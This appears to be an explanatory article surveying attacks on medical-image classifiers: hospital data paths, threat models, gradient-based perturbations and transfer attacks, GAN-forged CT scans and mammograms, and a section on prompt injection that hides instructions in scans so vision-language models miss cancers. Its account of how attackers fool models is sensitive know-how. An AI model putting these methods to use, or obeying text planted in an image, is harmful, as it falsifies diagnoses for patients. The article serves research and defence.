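# Tampering with medical images before a classifier reads them: threat models, insiders and data-pipeline risks

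## The path of a scan to the classifier, and the parts of a threat model

A diagnostic classifier is a model that takes a medical image and returns a finding, a score or a diagnosis. It might mark a possible tumour on a chest scan, or grade diabetic damage to a retina. Tampering means altering the image, or the model's training data, to make the result wrong. Before a scan reaches the model, it crosses a hospital network, sits in an archive and passes through software that resizes it, and a person with the right access could change it at any of those points. Someone could also corrupt the older scans used to train the model.

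Such classifiers are now ordinary products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, which it updated on September 4, 2026, according to its news page *CDRH New*. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list that month, 1,230 of them in radiology. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gave the FDA's own total in June as approximately 1,450. Both figures are probably slightly low, because the FDA doesn't list a device until its decision summary is public, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. The radiology count is also only a rough measure of the number of image classifiers, since it includes software that sharpens images or outlines organs and excludes devices for retinal photographs.

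### From the scanner to the worklist

When a family doctor orders a chest CT for a long-time smoker, the order goes first to the radiology information system, the software that stores a radiology department's orders, appointments and written reports. That system sends the patient's name, identity number and type of examination to the scanner, so the technologist can pick the patient from a list instead of typing in the details. The scanner rotates an X-ray tube around the chest, and its computer turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sections, or slices. The technologist checks at the scanner's workstation that the slices cover the lungs, then sends them off.

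Scans travel as DICOM files. DICOM is both the standard file format for medical images and the network protocol machines use to exchange them, so one manufacturer's scanner can send images to another manufacturer's archive. The pixel values in each file represent how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs X-rays, so falsifying them changes what the chest appears to contain. The file's header holds the patient's identity, the date, the thickness and position of the slice, and the numbers that software needs to interpret the pixels. Falsifying the header can attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient.

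The files arrive at the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), a study of forged lung cancers in CT scans, describes a PACS as a network around a central server, which receives scans from the imaging machines, stores them in a database and retrieves them for radiologists to analyse and annotate. Surgeons planning operations and radiologists comparing scans from different years use the same stored files. The stored file is the shared copy, meaning the version of a scan that clinicians, the archive and other software all use. A scan in transit from the scanner also counts as the shared copy, because all later versions derive from it.

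The classifier usually runs outside the PACS. A routing program called a gateway copies new scans that fit a rule (thin-slice CT of the chest, for example) and sends the copies to the classifier's server, in the hospital or in a vendor's data centre. If the gateway copies scans from the PACS, a scan that someone has already altered in the archive reaches the classifier as well as the radiologist. If the scanner sends scans to the PACS and the gateway in parallel, an alteration in the archive reaches only the radiologist.

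Preparation software then reshapes the copy to suit the model. A slice commonly measures 512 by 512 pixels, so 600 slices contain just over 157 million values, a size that Mirsky and colleagues mention for a 3D CT scan. The software resamples the slices to a standard spacing, since scale varies between scans, and trims away pixel values outside the range useful for lungs. It then cuts the chest into smaller blocks, because many models cannot process a whole scan at once. The result is the model's copy, which only the classifier reads. Normally nobody looks at it, and the server may delete it after the run.

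The classifier gives each suspicious spot a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) reports that business or clinical concerns often guide the choice of cut-off more than technology does. An attacker who wants a different answer only has to move the score across the cut-off, which may be a small change for a borderline nodule.

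The classifier's output goes back to the hospital as marks overlaid on the scan, and often as a flag that moves the patient up the worklist, the radiologist's queue of unread examinations. The radiologist opens the shared copy and writes a report, which the radiology information system delivers to the doctor who ordered the scan. That doctor may never open the images. Mirsky and colleagues point out that if someone falsifies the scan between the scanner and the reading, the radiologist and the reporting physician both believe the false version.

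### How archived scans become training data

A second path, for training, starts in the same archive. Supervised machine learning, the most common kind, has two phases. In training, software fits a function that maps a large set of images to their labels. In inference, the trained model applies that function to new images. The smoker's CT has so far been on the inference path, but the hospital may release it for training some months later.

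Software first de-identifies the scan by stripping the patient's name, number and usually the dates from the header, and sometimes text from the picture itself. This protects the patient but makes it harder to check a training image against the original afterwards. Privacy law may keep even de-identified scans inside the hospital or the country, so some developers use federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own scans and shares only the model updates, and the developer never sees the images.

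Next the scan needs a label. Radiologists can mark the nodules by hand, which is expensive, or language-processing software can extract findings from the written reports. Kulkarni and colleagues describe problems with both methods. Reports tend to omit findings irrelevant to the immediate clinical question, and radiologists disagree with each other. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study by Sakurada and colleagues that measured agreement on chest X-rays at kappa values between 0.24 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Labelling projects still generally rely on a single reader. When labels made in good faith are this noisy, a few deliberately false ones (a form of data poisoning) would be hard to detect.

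Developers also harmonise the images, adjusting brightness, orientation and scale so that scans from different machines look alike. But Glocker and colleagues, cited by Kulkarni and colleagues, found that models could still easily identify which site an image came from after a state-of-the-art preparation routine. A model can evidently detect traces in the data that its developers tried to remove.

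Training continues after the product ships, because a model's performance decays as hospitals replace scanners and patient groups change. The remedy is to compare the model's output with a sample that people have labelled, and to retrain it on recent data either when performance drops below a set level or on a schedule. The Congressional Research Service explains that US rules let a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan" and then make them without a new submission. Retraining joins the two paths, because a scan that someone altered in the PACS to deceive one radiologist can end up in the training set for the next version of the model.

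### With and without a clinician

In the hospital, a classifier flags lung nodules, small round spots that are sometimes early cancers, while a radiologist reads the same scan. The classifier may reorder the worklist or catch something a tired reader would miss, but the radiologist makes the diagnosis. Most imaging AI has worked roughly this way, alongside a doctor.

In the unattended setting, a clinic, a screening unit or a patient submits images to a classifier owned by someone else, either an insurer or a screening programme, and the classifier's output decides the outcome without a clinician looking at the images. The insurer is a hypothetical example, but screening has real cases. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the Berlin company Vara has obtained European certification for software that closes some breast-screening cases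 by itself. The software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist still reads every other examination. The certificate covers only organised population screening, not women with symptoms. Vara estimates that around 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, so the share that no one reads could become large, though any rollout depends on national guidelines.

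Under this arrangement, a radiologist will see a healthy mammogram that someone has altered to look suspicious, but a cancerous one altered to look clearly normal may be closed with no human reading. Vara says its monitoring system returns a site to full radiologist reading when daily performance signals leave set limits. That should catch a drifting model or a faulty machine, but a single altered examination would probably not move those signals.

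An American example is AEYE Health's system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease from pictures taken with a handheld camera. A company announcement in Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* describes the system as "fully autonomous" and reports a sensitivity of 92% to 93% in the company's two trials. It is unclear how many authorised devices work without a clinician. Mesko breaks the FDA's list down by specialty and route to market, and the Congressional Research Service describes the usual risk class, but neither separates out the devices that work without a clinician.

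### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach, what they know and what limits them. Without one, a claim that someone can fool a classifier means little, since almost any system fails against a person who controls all of it. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, sort attackers by identity, capability, knowledge and goal. The attackers they consider are patients, healthcare staff, companies that run models for hospitals, third parties such as insurers, and cybercriminals. Capability corresponds to access, which ranges from sending images to a model and seeing the answers, through changing the images it receives in use, to controlling the training data or the model itself. For medical images, it helps to list the attacker's constraints separately, because an expert often looks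 at the same material as the classifier.

Filled in for one attack in the hospital setting, the five parts look like this:

| Part | What it covers | One case in the hospital setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who acts | A criminal outside the hospital who has gained a foothold on its internal network |
| Goal | The result they want | A real nodule in one chosen patient goes unreported |
| Access | What they can read or change | The scan on its way from scanner to PACS, and so the shared copy; not the classifier's server or its training data |
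| Knowledge | What they know about the system | That the hospital runs a nodule classifier, but not its parameters or its cut-off |
| Constraints | What limits them | A radiologist reads the same scan and may have earlier ones for comparison; the change has to be in place before the reading; the files must still open normally |

An attacker with the same access could have other goals. Mirsky and colleagues consider attackers who add evidence of disease as well as those who remove it, with motives including money, revenge and politics. For example, a candidate who learns of a cancer may withdraw from an election. They also distinguish targeted attacks, on a particular patient, from untargeted ones, on anyone who comes in for a scan. Untargeted attacks are easier because the attacker doesn't need to find one person's scan or lure that person to the hospital.

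A change in one row tends to change the others. If the criminal has access to the classifier's server instead of the scanner's connection, the radiologist sees an untouched scan with the nodule still in it. An insurer may have a stronger motive than the criminal but less access. Chang and colleagues think such organisations may have the strongest financial incentive of all to manipulate healthcare AI, but would more likely work with somebody else because they have so little access of their own. Two attackers who cooperate can combine access and knowledge that neither has alone.

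An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and black-box if they do not. A white-box attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would shift the score. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit images and study the outputs, which is easier when the system returns a confidence score than when it returns only a yes or a no. Chang and colleagues add a gray-box case, in which the attacker works on a similar model or dataset as a stand-in. They expect doctors and nurses usually to have black-box access, and the company that hosts the model to have white-box knowledge. The criminal in the table may need neither the parameters nor access to the model, because the classifier cannot find a nodule that has been removed from the shared copy.

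Security specialists also divide attacks by the kind of harm. An attack on integrity makes data or results false. An attack on confidentiality exposes private information, such as patient records or the model's parameters. An attack on availability stops a system from working, as ransomware does when it locks an archive. Tampering with scans is an attack on integrity. One form of it uses adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% concerned adversarial examples and 8.2% concerned availability.

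Mirsky and colleagues judged in 2019 that healthcare security policies mostly dealt with privacy, meaning who may see the data, and much less with whether the data stay correct and available. A hospital with such a policy might log everyone who opened a scan and still have no way to notice that its pixels had changed. In one of their scenarios, an attacker exploits this gap by altering a few scans in the archive and demanding payment to reveal which ones. Every file still opens, but the hospital cannot rely on any of them until it knows which were altered.

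## Adversarial perturbations: changes that mislead the model but not the reader

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, computed to make a model err and usually too small for a person to notice. For example, an attacker who wants a lung nodule to go unreported can leave it in the scan and imperceptibly adjust pixel values across the image in a pattern that lowers the classifier's score.

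Ordinary faults change pixels too, and can do a lot of damage. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a model that was right on 90.68% of clean images of colon tissue. With motion blur, it gave the right answer only about 40% of the time. For random corruption like this, they ask how likely an error is. For an adversarial perturbation, they ask what the worst error is within a fixed distance of the original image, because the attacker will go looking for it. In symbols, the attacker wants

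$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $\delta$ is the change added to it. The correct label is $y$, and the model's parameters are $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. In most work on medical images, it applies to each pixel value separately, so no value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

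### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. A colour picture 224 pixels on each side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1 and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, so that no single pixel affects the score much.

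The attacker adds 0.02 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, by 0.00002 on average, and over 150,528 inputs the changes add up to about 3. If the original score was −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of disease of about 18%, the new score is +1.5, or about 82%. No input has moved by more than 2% of its range, about five of the 255 steps between black and white.

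Random noise of the same size would barely change the probability, because about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it. If all the weights were equal in size, the typical net shift in the score would be about 0.008. The attack works because the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight.

Real image classifiers are neural networks, which are not linear. But according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), they contain many parts that behave linearly over short distances, and researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to those parts. Close to any one image, the network's score is roughly a weighted sum, with weights specific to that image.

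### Computing the perturbation

Those local weights come from the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's parameters and reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method in the medical studies, takes many smaller steps. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write the update as

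$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{x}^{\epsilon}\left\{x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, y)\right)\right\}$$

- $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ steps. The process starts from the original, $x$.
- $f(x^{(i)};\theta)$ is the output of the model $f$, with parameters $\theta$, for that image.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
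- $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and discards the size.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, the amount by which each pixel value moves in one step.
- $\mathrm{clip}_{x}^{\epsilon}$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. This is the "projection" in the method's name.

One step would be enough for a linear model, because the weight on each pixel is the same whatever the image. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD recalculates it at each step. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces the correct label with the target label in the loss and reduces the loss instead of increasing it. If there are only two possible labels, the attacker has the same aim in both versions, since there is only one wrong label.

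### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson's group built three classifiers modelled on the best-known medical image systems of the time. One checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer, another checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the third checked magnified photographs of skin for melanoma. All three were ResNet-50 networks, a common design. The group started with a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

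The table gives the accuracy of each classifier on untouched images and under each attack, as Finlayson and colleagues report it.

| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
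| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch made from a genuine image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The white-box attack reduced accuracy to 0%, much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. A high confidence score therefore doesn't show that an image is intact.

An adversarial patch is a visible picture placed over part of the image, and the attacker does not try to keep the change small. The researchers optimised each patch over the whole training set, in many positions and at many angles, so that one patch would work on any image. An attacker can therefore prepare it without the victim's scan, and could even put it in front of the camera as a physical object. A radiologist would notice the patch at once, so it would be most useful where nobody looks at the images.

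As a control, the group made patches from the genuine images that each model had most confidently assigned to the wanted class. These reduced accuracy much less than the adversarial patches did, which suggests that the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the picture or add a convincing example of disease. On chest X-rays, however, accuracy stayed at 92.1% with the genuine patches while the AUROC dropped from 0.937 to 0.539. The AUROC (or AUC) is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The genuine patches had therefore nearly destroyed the model's ability to tell diseased images from healthy ones, and accuracy probably held up because most of the test X-rays were healthy. The adversarial patches still did far more harm, with AUROCs of 0.004 or less on all three tasks.

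The black-box results are the weakest part of the evidence because they don't cover an attacker who guesses the victim model's architecture or pretraining wrong. Finlayson and colleagues computed the perturbations on a second, independently trained model, then gave the altered images to the victim. Both models had the same architecture and the same ImageNet starting point, so the attacker did not know the victim's parameters but had guessed almost everything else correctly. That assumption was more plausible in 2018 than it sounds, because most successful medical classifiers used one of a few standard pretrained networks.

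### Transfer from a surrogate model

The stand-in model in an attack like this is called a surrogate. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate, where the gradients are available, and hopes it transfers to the target. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between diseased and healthy images, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary is likely to push it across the other's.

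Bortsova's group measured how much this depends on what the two models have in common. Their attacker could alter the target classifier's input images but could not see its parameters or send it trial images. They tested retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, using two network designs. They also split each training set in half so that a surrogate could learn from different patients than the target. The table shows their results for the target's AUC before and after attack.

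| What the surrogate and the target had in common | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining, design and data | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| ImageNet pretraining and data | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Design and data, neither pretrained | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Design only, neither pretrained | 0.86 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.67 |
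| Neither design nor data, neither pretrained | 0.86 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.74 |

The top row is close to the 2018 set-up, and the attack on retinal images causes a similarly complete failure. When the surrogate and target have nothing in common, the attack still lowers performance, but the target keeps most of its ability. Pretraining made the retinal and chest X-ray models easier to attack and the lymph-node models harder to attack. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that this matches how much pretraining had helped the models, which was a lot for retinas, a little for chest X-rays and not at all for lymph nodes. Their explanation is that two models that benefit from ImageNet both keep features learned from it, which makes them more alike. That seems plausible, though three tasks are few to establish a pattern. An attacker who guesses wrong about pretraining loses much of the advantage.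 Perturbations from a surrogate without pretraining lowered the pretrained retinal model's AUC only from 0.94 to 0.80, even though the two models shared the same design and data.

Training on private scans does not necessarily protect a company's model from attack. In a further test, the target was trained on only about 3,900 retinal images and the surrogate on a separate, much larger set. When both models were pretrained and had the same design, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pretraining, the attack had almost no effect, but the target's AUC was only 0.61 before the attack, too low for anyone to deploy it.

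These perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 1% of its full range. To check that the pattern of changes caused the damage, the researchers also scrambled the positions of the changes while keeping their sizes. The scrambled changes lowered the AUC by at most 0.01 at this limit, which is consistent with the linear example.

It is less certain whether a reader would notice the changes. Comparing images side by side, the researchers found the changes almost imperceptible in the retinal and lymph-node images but already visible, though subtle, in the chest X-rays. They judged this themselves and say a blinded study with medical experts would be better. In black-box attacks, the perturbations became visible before they reached full strength, so an attacker without the target's parameters may have to choose between a reliable attack and an invisible one.

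### Diffusion models, tokenizers and vision-language models

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to redraw each X-ray. The attack adjusts the diffusion model's text input until the classifier errs. The result looks like a slightly different X-ray, without the grainy pattern that older methods can leave.

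The attack is white-box, since it needs the classifier's gradients, and the researchers did not test whether it transfers. They report AUROCs rather than a success rate. Three classifiers for detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) scored between 0.68 and 0.79 on untouched images and between 0.39 and 0.56 on attacked ones. For classifiers covering many diseases, the range fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. Pal and colleagues report that their attack did more damage than PGD, but their PGD results look oddly weak, and PGD may have been poorly tuned. It lowered the AUROC of a ResNet looking for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas in 2018 white-box PGD took a ResNet-50 to zero on all three tasks.

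A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of the images in the multi-disease test. In about a quarter of the multi-disease images, then, the change also misled the clinician, or at least altered what they saw. Only one clinician seems to have assessed the images.

Another group attacked the image tokenizer, a component that many newer models share. It converts a picture into a sequence of codes, or tokens, which the rest of the system processes in place of pixels. Developers often publish their tokenizers' parameters, so an attacker can have white-box access to the tokenizer while knowing nothing about the private model that uses it.

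Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, compared two attackers with different levels of access, both limited to changes of about two grey levels out of 255. The first had the correct labels and the gradients of a classifier that reads a picture rebuilt from the tokens. That classifier's AUC fell to 0.013 or less on all four tokenizers. The second had only the public tokenizer, and altered the image to move the tokenizer's internal representation as far as possible from the original. This attack mostly spared the rebuilt pictures but damaged classifiers that read the tokens directly. The AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.239 with MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, and from 0.907 to 0.721 with UniTok, a general-purpose tokenizer with the same design. With the other two tokenizers, it fell by less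 than 0.1.

The second attack also worked on LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and replies in text. Loughzali and colleagues used 99 questions that the model had answered correctly, all about the type of image or the part of the body. After the attack, it got 59% right at the smallest bound they tried, 13% at twice that bound and 1% at four times that bound. Random noise at the largest bound left 98% of the answers correct.

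This attacker can't choose which way the diagnosis changes, because the attack doesn't use the diagnosis. At the largest bound, LLaVA-Med called all 7 healthy retinas diseased and all 6 malignant skin lesions benign, counting only images it had judged correctly before, but it called only 3 of 10 diseased retinas healthy. Some of the errors would also be hard to miss, such as describing a retina as an abdominal region showing the liver. The samples are tiny, and the researchers tested only this vision-language model.

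The third approach assumes the least access. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public image encoders, then tested the altered images on six vision-language models without using those models' parameters. Their method changes only the background outside the diseased area, to draw the model's attention there. They used 1,000 images, including X-rays, MRI scans and skin photographs.

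For their main measure, Ghosh and colleagues had another language model score how far each answer had become wrong but clinically plausible. The average scores, which are not success rates, were 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for QwenVL, 0.68 for the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision and about 0.39 for MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason step by step. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, they report a success rate above 90% for BioMedLlama-Vision, but they counted any wrong class as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen wrong diagnosis.

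These changes were larger, up to 16 grey levels out of 255. Cutting the limit to 4 reduced the QwenVL score from 0.74 to 0.43. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the images as better preserved than those from two rival attacks. This doesn't establish that a radiologist would miss the change, although the paper describes the images as good enough to deceive human experts.

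### Instructions written into an image

Vision-language models follow written instructions and can read text inside a picture, so an attacker can write a sentence onto a scan telling the model to report that the organ looks healthy. This attack, called prompt injection, requires only the ability to change the picture or the accompanying text before it reaches the model. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model. A nodule classifier that takes in pixels and returns a score can't be instructed this way, although stray text might still affect its score.

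Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested hidden instructions on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They used three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, and three each of endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of melanomas. They asked four models to describe each image and placed the hidden instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. Instructions inside images appeared in large, clear letters, in low contrast or in tiny type. They made 594 attacks in all, none of which used the models' parameters.

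| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate in the last column is roughly the increase in missed cancers, so it excludes cancers that the model would have missed anyway. Even without tampering, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the lesions, all of which looked highly suspicious, so none of the models was close to being a dependable diagnostic tool.

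Making the instruction harder for people to see sometimes made it less effective on the model. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers with low-contrast text, against 69% with clear text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% against 58%. GPT-4o and Reka Core were about as easy to mislead with faint or tiny text as with large letters. Placing the instruction in the preceding image worked less well overall. Because every patient had cancer, Clusmann and colleagues could measure only whether an injection makes a model miss disease, not whether it can make a model report disease that isn't there.

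Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) later tested both directions on video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They gave four models 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy with eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a sponge left in the body. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 80% of the time on untouched clips. Its accuracy fell to 45% when a false statement was in the text prompt and to 50% when it was on screen for the whole clip. The other three models fell from 65–74% to 16–26%. Text that appeared on screen only briefly lowered accuracy less.

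In the bleeding tests, which used ten clips with bleeding and ten without, a false report of bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues also disguised the message as device information, which a surgeon might well overlook because screens in operating theatres normally show so much of it. On clips with bleeding, the disguised message cut GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the same drop as the undisguised text caused, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 100% to 93%.

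The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more or less resistant. Metadata, such as the header of a DICOM file, could also carry instructions. Clusmann and colleagues list this possibility, but their experiments covered only prompts and images. Few people read the free-text fields in a header, but an instruction there can reach the model only if the surrounding software passes those fields on with the image.

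## Forged and substituted scans: changes that mislead people as well

Forgery adds or removes visible medical evidence in a scan. For example, someone might add a nodule to a chest CT, or replace a real one with healthy-looking lung, which changes what the scan shows to a radiologist as well as to a classifier. Substitution replaces the scan with a genuine scan of another patient, or of the same patient on another date.

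Forged and substituted scans change the visible medical evidence, whereas adversarial perturbations leave it intact. The amount of change doesn't reliably distinguish them, because a perturbation may alter every pixel and leave a nodule in plain view, while a forger can remove the nodule by altering well under a thousandth of the scan's values. Some attacks fall between forgery and perturbation. Pal and colleagues redrew chest X-rays to mislead classifiers, but the images that also changed the clinician's interpretation were in effect forgeries.

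### How CT-GAN fills in part of a scan

Forging a CT scan by hand is slow and difficult. Tumours extend through several slices and often attach to an airway or the lung wall, and each scanner leaves its own pattern of noise, so a nodule copied from another patient tends to clash with its surroundings. CT-GAN, which Mirsky and colleagues built, automates the work with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks. The generator produces images, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

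CT-GAN's generators learn in-painting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. During training, the software blanks out the centre of a small block of lung tissue, and the generator fills the gap using the tissue around it. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on blocks containing nodules at least 10 mm across, so it puts a large nodule in any block it completes. They trained the other on blocks with only benign nodules under 3 mm, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks nearly healthy.

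To forge a scan, the software cuts out a block at the chosen place, blanks its centre, fills the gap using one of the generators, and blends the block back in, leaving the rest of the scan unchanged. Because the generator's output depends on the surrounding tissue, a new nodule can connect to the airway beside it. All the training scans came from a free public collection of 888 chest CTs, so a forger would not need a hospital's private data to build such a tool.

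### What the radiologists saw

Mirsky and colleagues tested the forgeries on three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and on a lung cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. In the blind trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The researchers had added nodules to 30 scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The other 20 were untouched, half with cancer and half without. In the open trial, the researchers explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans, five of each of the four kinds.

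An attack succeeded if the reader reached the false diagnosis. The paper gives two sets of success rates:

| Where in the paper | Injection, blind | Removal, blind | Injection, after warning | Removal, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results section | 99.2% | 95.8% | 70% | 90% |
| Introduction | 99% | 94% | 60% | 87% |

The results section is the fuller account, and its figures are the ones to quote. The introduction's figures probably differ because they cover only the radiologists, while the averages in the results section also include the model. Three radiologists misled 60% of the time and a model misled every time give an average of 70%, and the other pairs of figures fit the same pattern. The paper's detailed breakdown of the blind trial doesn't quite match either set. It puts removal at 87% to 93% per patient for the radiologists and at 87% for the model, although the text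 describes the model as completely fooled.

These discrepancies don't change the main finding. The radiologists were not careless, since in the blind trial they recognised all the untouched healthy scans and missed only one cancer in 30 readings of untouched scans from cancer patients. They judged that about a third of the patients with injected nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything in the scans had looked abnormal, only one radiologist mentioned something, a little noise where a nodule had been.

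The warning helped more against injection than against removal, perhaps because an injected nodule gives a suspicious reader something to examine. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several injections. But warned readers identified only 2 of 30 removals and flagged five untouched places as removals. They also had little confidence in their answers, so Mirsky and colleagues doubt that a radiologist with such suspicions would report them. The open trial was small. Three people each read five injected scans, so a 60% success rate would mean nine of 15 readings.

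The researchers also checked whether a forger needs a GAN. As a control, they automatically pasted real nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans and mixed these with ten genuine cancer scans. One of the three radiologists spent about two hours on the 20 scans and caught all ten fakes, but also called three of the genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, had visible borders or carried the wrong noise. This radiologist knew to look for fakes, so the result should be compared with the open trial, not with the 99.2%. The same radiologist had also noticed the telltale pattern in CT-GAN's injections. The control shows that an alert expert can detect crude automatic pasting, but an unsuspecting one might still miss it.

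CT-GAN's training and test scans came from the same public collection, so its generators had learned from images much like the ones they altered. A real attacker might lack this advantage. Mirsky and colleagues also intercepted scans in a working hospital, with its permission, but they tested the radiologists on the public scans.

### Forged mammograms

Two years later, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested both a model and human readers on mammograms. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women to train and test a breast cancer classifier and two GANs, one to insert cancerous tissue and the other to remove it. They measured how often a forged image made the classifier reverse a diagnosis it had got right on the original.

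Forgery reversed 251 of 363 correct diagnoses, or 69.1%. Removal worked on 42 of 44 cancers (95.5%) and insertion on 209 of 319 healthy images (65.5%). The lower rate for insertion may be due as much to the classifier as to the forgeries, since the classifier detected only 59.5% of the real cancers in the test set and flagged forged cancers about as often as real ones.

Five breast imaging radiologists then looked at a mixture of real and forged images. They only had to label each image real, fake or unsure, whereas CT-GAN's readers had to make a diagnosis. They next studied 100 forgeries, each beside its original and a picture of the difference, and repeated the test on new images.

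| Experience in breast imaging | Fakes recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Before training, the readers recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and experience did not predict who did well. After training, only the reader with 12 years' experience was clearly better at telling real from fake. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more fakes but also labelled more real images as fake, so their overall accuracy barely changed (58% before, 57% after).

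These numbers can't be compared directly with CT-GAN's, because a radiologist can misread a forged mammogram without wondering whether it is real. Zhou and colleagues also shrank the images to roughly half their original width and height so that the GANs could handle them. Radiologists normally read mammograms at full resolution, where flaws in a forgery might be easier to see. But the two readers who also tried a still smaller version generally did better on it, so higher resolution doesn't necessarily make a fake easier to detect.

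### Newer editing tools

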